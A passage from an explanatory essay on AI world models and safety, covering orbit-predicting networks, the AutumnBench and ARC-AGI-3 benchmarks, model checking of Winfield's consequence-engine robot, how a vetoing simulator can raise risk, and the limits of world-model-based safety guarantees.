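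r(t+Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t−Δt) − GM × r(t) / |r(t)|³ × Δt²

Here r is the planet's position relative to the sun, M is the sun's mass and Δt is the time between observations. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. For example, suppose GM = 1, Δt = 0.2, and the planet has moved from (0.98, −0.20) to (1, 0) since the previous observation. Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.02, 0.20), but gravity brings it to (0.98, 0.20) instead.

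When the network could use only two positions, the researchers could read the force from its internal numbers almost exactly (R² of about 0.999). When it could use 100, they could read the force less well (about 0.9) but could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost exactly (about 0.998). With the longer history, the network was fitting an ellipse to the positions, as Kepler did, and it predicted more accurately because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise.

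Anyone who chose between these two networks by accuracy would therefore pick the one without the force. That would be a mistake if something could push the planet. After a collision, the old ellipse no longer applies, but the force law and two new positions are enough to work out the new path. An agent faces the same problem when it tries to predict the results of its own pushes. However, Liu and colleagues only speculate that the Newtonian network would cope better with unfamiliar cases. They also studied a simpler world, with one planet and a sun of fixed mass. They showed that the force was present in the network but, unlike Vafa and colleagues, did not test whether the network could use it for a new task.

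### Learning an unfamiliar world

The taxi and orbit tests examine what a network learned during long training. Other tests put an agent in a small world it has never seen and measure what it can learn there.

In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built 43 such worlds on coloured grids for their benchmark, AutumnBench. The worlds include simple strategy games and simulations of growing plants. The agent first explores a world freely, with no goal or reward, and can restart it any number of times. It must then fill in a hidden part of a scene, notice when one of the rules changes, or reach a target arrangement.

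For each problem, the researchers took the 80th percentile of 20 human attempts, which gave an average score of 90.2%. The best of the five AI models in the original comparison, OpenAI's o3, scored 27.5%, and Anthropic's later Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.9%. The comparison favours people, since each model had only one attempt per problem. It also predates the newest models.

How the models explored is more informative than the gap in scores. People often restarted a world and repeated nearly the same actions, as an experimenter would to check a result. Claude 4 Sonnet never restarted in 31 of the 43 worlds. In hidden-scene problems, models sometimes acknowledged that what they saw contradicted a rule they had inferred earlier, but still answered using that rule.

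Warrier and colleagues also tested a program that had the exact rules of every world. It still did significantly worse than people on all three kinds of problem. A bad score on AutumnBench can therefore mean that the agent has a bad model or that it can't reason well with a good one.

The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, goes further by not revealing the goal. An agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a handful of possible actions. It has to discover what they do and what counts as winning, over a series of levels that combine more and more rules. At least two members of the public had to complete each game at first sight before the foundation included it. The score for a level depends on the number of actions:

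level score = min(1.15, human actions / agent's actions)²

An agent scores 1% on a level if it takes 100 actions where a good human player takes 10. Later levels count for more, so an agent can't score well by finishing only the easy ones.

In March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's Standard harness, the software that passes observations to a model and manages its memory. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing long histories.

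These scores are much better evidence of a usable world model than a record of valid taxi routes. The games were new to the agent, it had no instructions, and the designers rejected levels that random play could win more than once in 10,000 attempts. An agent that needs about as few actions as a person must be predicting something correctly. The difference between the two harnesses also suggests that much of Astra's weakness on the Standard harness came from lacking a good way to keep track of what it had already seen.

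Agents with similar scores can still perform very differently. One that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline would score about 63%. Another could score 67% by matching people on the first four levels of each five-level game and never finishing the last, which combines the game's rules. A harness can also make a score misleading. In the foundation's early tests, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game with a harness built by researchers who had studied a few public games, but stayed at 0% on another. The improvement came partly from people's knowledge of how to play.

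Even an agent with a perfect score may lack much of what the delivery robot needs. Nothing in these games moves while the agent is thinking, and trying an action to see what it does uses only one turn, no matter what the action destroys. An agent can also score highly without modelling parts of the game that it doesn't need in order to win, and those parts often include harm to bystanders.

### What a proof about Winfield's robot covers

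Formal verification is an attempt to prove something about all of an agent's behaviour, which a test can only sample. Engineers distinguish verification from validation, which means checking whether the assumptions behind the proof fit the real world. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Alan Winfield applied formal verification to the decisions of a consequence engine. They used a model checker, a program that works through every possible run of a simplified system and reports any that breaks a stated requirement.

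Model checking is stronger than testing because it can cover every case. For example, suppose a robot has four actions, and each has two danger scores, one for the robot and one for the human. If each score can be 0, 4 or 10, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible sets of scores. A model checker can go through all of them and confirm that the robot never selects an action when another would be less dangerous for the human.

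That proves that the robot applies its rule correctly to the scores. The scores could still be wrong, because they depend on the simulator, the tracker that supplies everyone's position and the people who decided how dangerous a collision is.

The proof also depends on choosing the right requirement. When Winfield's e-puck wavered between two stand-ins for humans and saved neither, each of its choices followed the rule, so a checker that examined one decision at a time would have found no fault. To catch the problem, the designers would have had to require that the robot complete at least one rescue when it had time, and check whole sequences of decisions.

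### When a veto makes a robot less safe

An imperfect simulator can make a robot less safe than it would be without one, even if the simulator can only veto actions. Winfield has argued that it can't, but a simulator that wrongly vetoes the safe action and wrongly passes a dangerous one steers the robot towards harm.

Suppose the robot's ordinary controller has to choose between a slow push, which is safe, and a quick push, which is dangerous. Left alone, it chooses the quick push with probability d. The simulator wrongly vetoes the slow push with probability f and wrongly passes the quick one with probability m. If it vetoes both, the robot stands still. If the two mistakes are independent, the chance of a quick push becomes:

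m × (d + (1 − d) × f)

With f = 0.1 and m = 0.2, this gives:

| Chance of a quick push without the simulator | With the simulator |
|---|---|
| 50% | 11% |
| 10% | 3.8% |
| 1% | 2.2% |

The same simulator makes a careless robot much safer but more than doubles the risk from a careful one. It leaves the risk unchanged when the robot's controller errs about 2.4% of the time. In practice, the two mistakes may also occur together, because a single error about which way the door swings could make the safe push look dangerous and the dangerous one look safe.

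Winfield's claim does hold for a stricter design, in which the robot stops whenever the simulator vetoes its first choice. The chance of a quick push is then m × d, which can't be more than d. But this only makes the robot safer if stopping is safe. When the parcel is an adrenaline injector, a wrong veto may lead to the patient's death.

The rule Winfield and colleagues gave their e-puck adds another risk, because it can make the robot collide with someone to keep them out of a hole. Suppose a robot with this rule passes people near a hole 1,000 times, and 10 of them are about to fall in. Its simulator correctly predicts 95% of the falls, but it also predicts a fall for 5% of the people who are safe. The robot will stop about 10 people from falling and deliberately run into about 50 who were in no danger. On the e-puck's scale, a fall scores 10 and a collision 4, so each rescue prevents 6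 points of danger. If those scores can be added up, the rescues prevent 57 points in total and the needless collisions cause 198. The rule does more good than harm only if the simulator wrongly predicts a fall for less than about 1.4% of the people who are safe.

### Guarantees that depend on a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes making a world model part of the proof that an AI system is safe. The world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The world model doesn't have to be complete, but it should include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, overestimate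 what might happen.

For the delivery robot, this could mean assuming that the cleaner may move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, instead of predicting where the cleaner will go. A plan that is safe for every such movement is safe for the one the cleaner actually makes. The proof then needs only a correct speed limit, which is far easier to establish than a correct forecast.

Since the proof is about the model, the real risk also depends on how often the model is wrong:

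real risk ≤ proven limit + probability that the model is wrong × risk when it is wrong

Suppose a verifier proves that the risk of injury is at most one in a million per trip, provided the model is right. Suppose also that the model is wrong on one trip in 1,000, for instance because someone has left a ladder where the model allows none, and that a tenth of those trips injure somebody. The total risk is then about 101 in a million. Almost all of it comes from trips where the model is wrong, which the proof doesn't cover, so a stricter proof would hardly help.

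Andrew Dickson centred his criticism on this in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that proofs work on fully specified systems of symbols, and that we have nothing like a complete set of rules for physics, chemistry or biology. Even with such rules, a system would need accurate data about the starting conditions. The objection is strongest against broad guarantees, such as that an AI system will never help to cause an epidemic. It is weaker against narrow ones, such as that a robot's arm will never exceed a certain force near a person, because engineers can measure the relevant quantities and add a safety margin.

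Designers could write the world model by hand or try to extract it from a trained network, but extraction still has a long way to go. In 2026, Beckmann and colleagues could compare a network's map with the truth only because they had a complete map of Manhattan, in which every turn has one fixed result. They leave more complex worlds to future research. Their result also shows that an accurate map doesn't guarantee correct behavior, since a network can contain one and still produce routes that depart from it.

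Moral dilemmas create a further difficulty for guarantees. If the specification says that nobody may face more than a 1% risk, and the push and the detour both exceed it, the verifier rejects both plans and doesn't help the robot choose between them. The designers could instead ask for the plan with the lowest proven limit on the risk, but a cautious model can rank the plans wrongly. Suppose the push has a 2% risk of serious harm, but the proven limit is 10% because the model allows for every way the cleaner might move. The detour has a 5% risk to the patient and a proven limit of 6%. Both proofs are valid, but the robot would take the detour, even though its real risk is more than twice as high.
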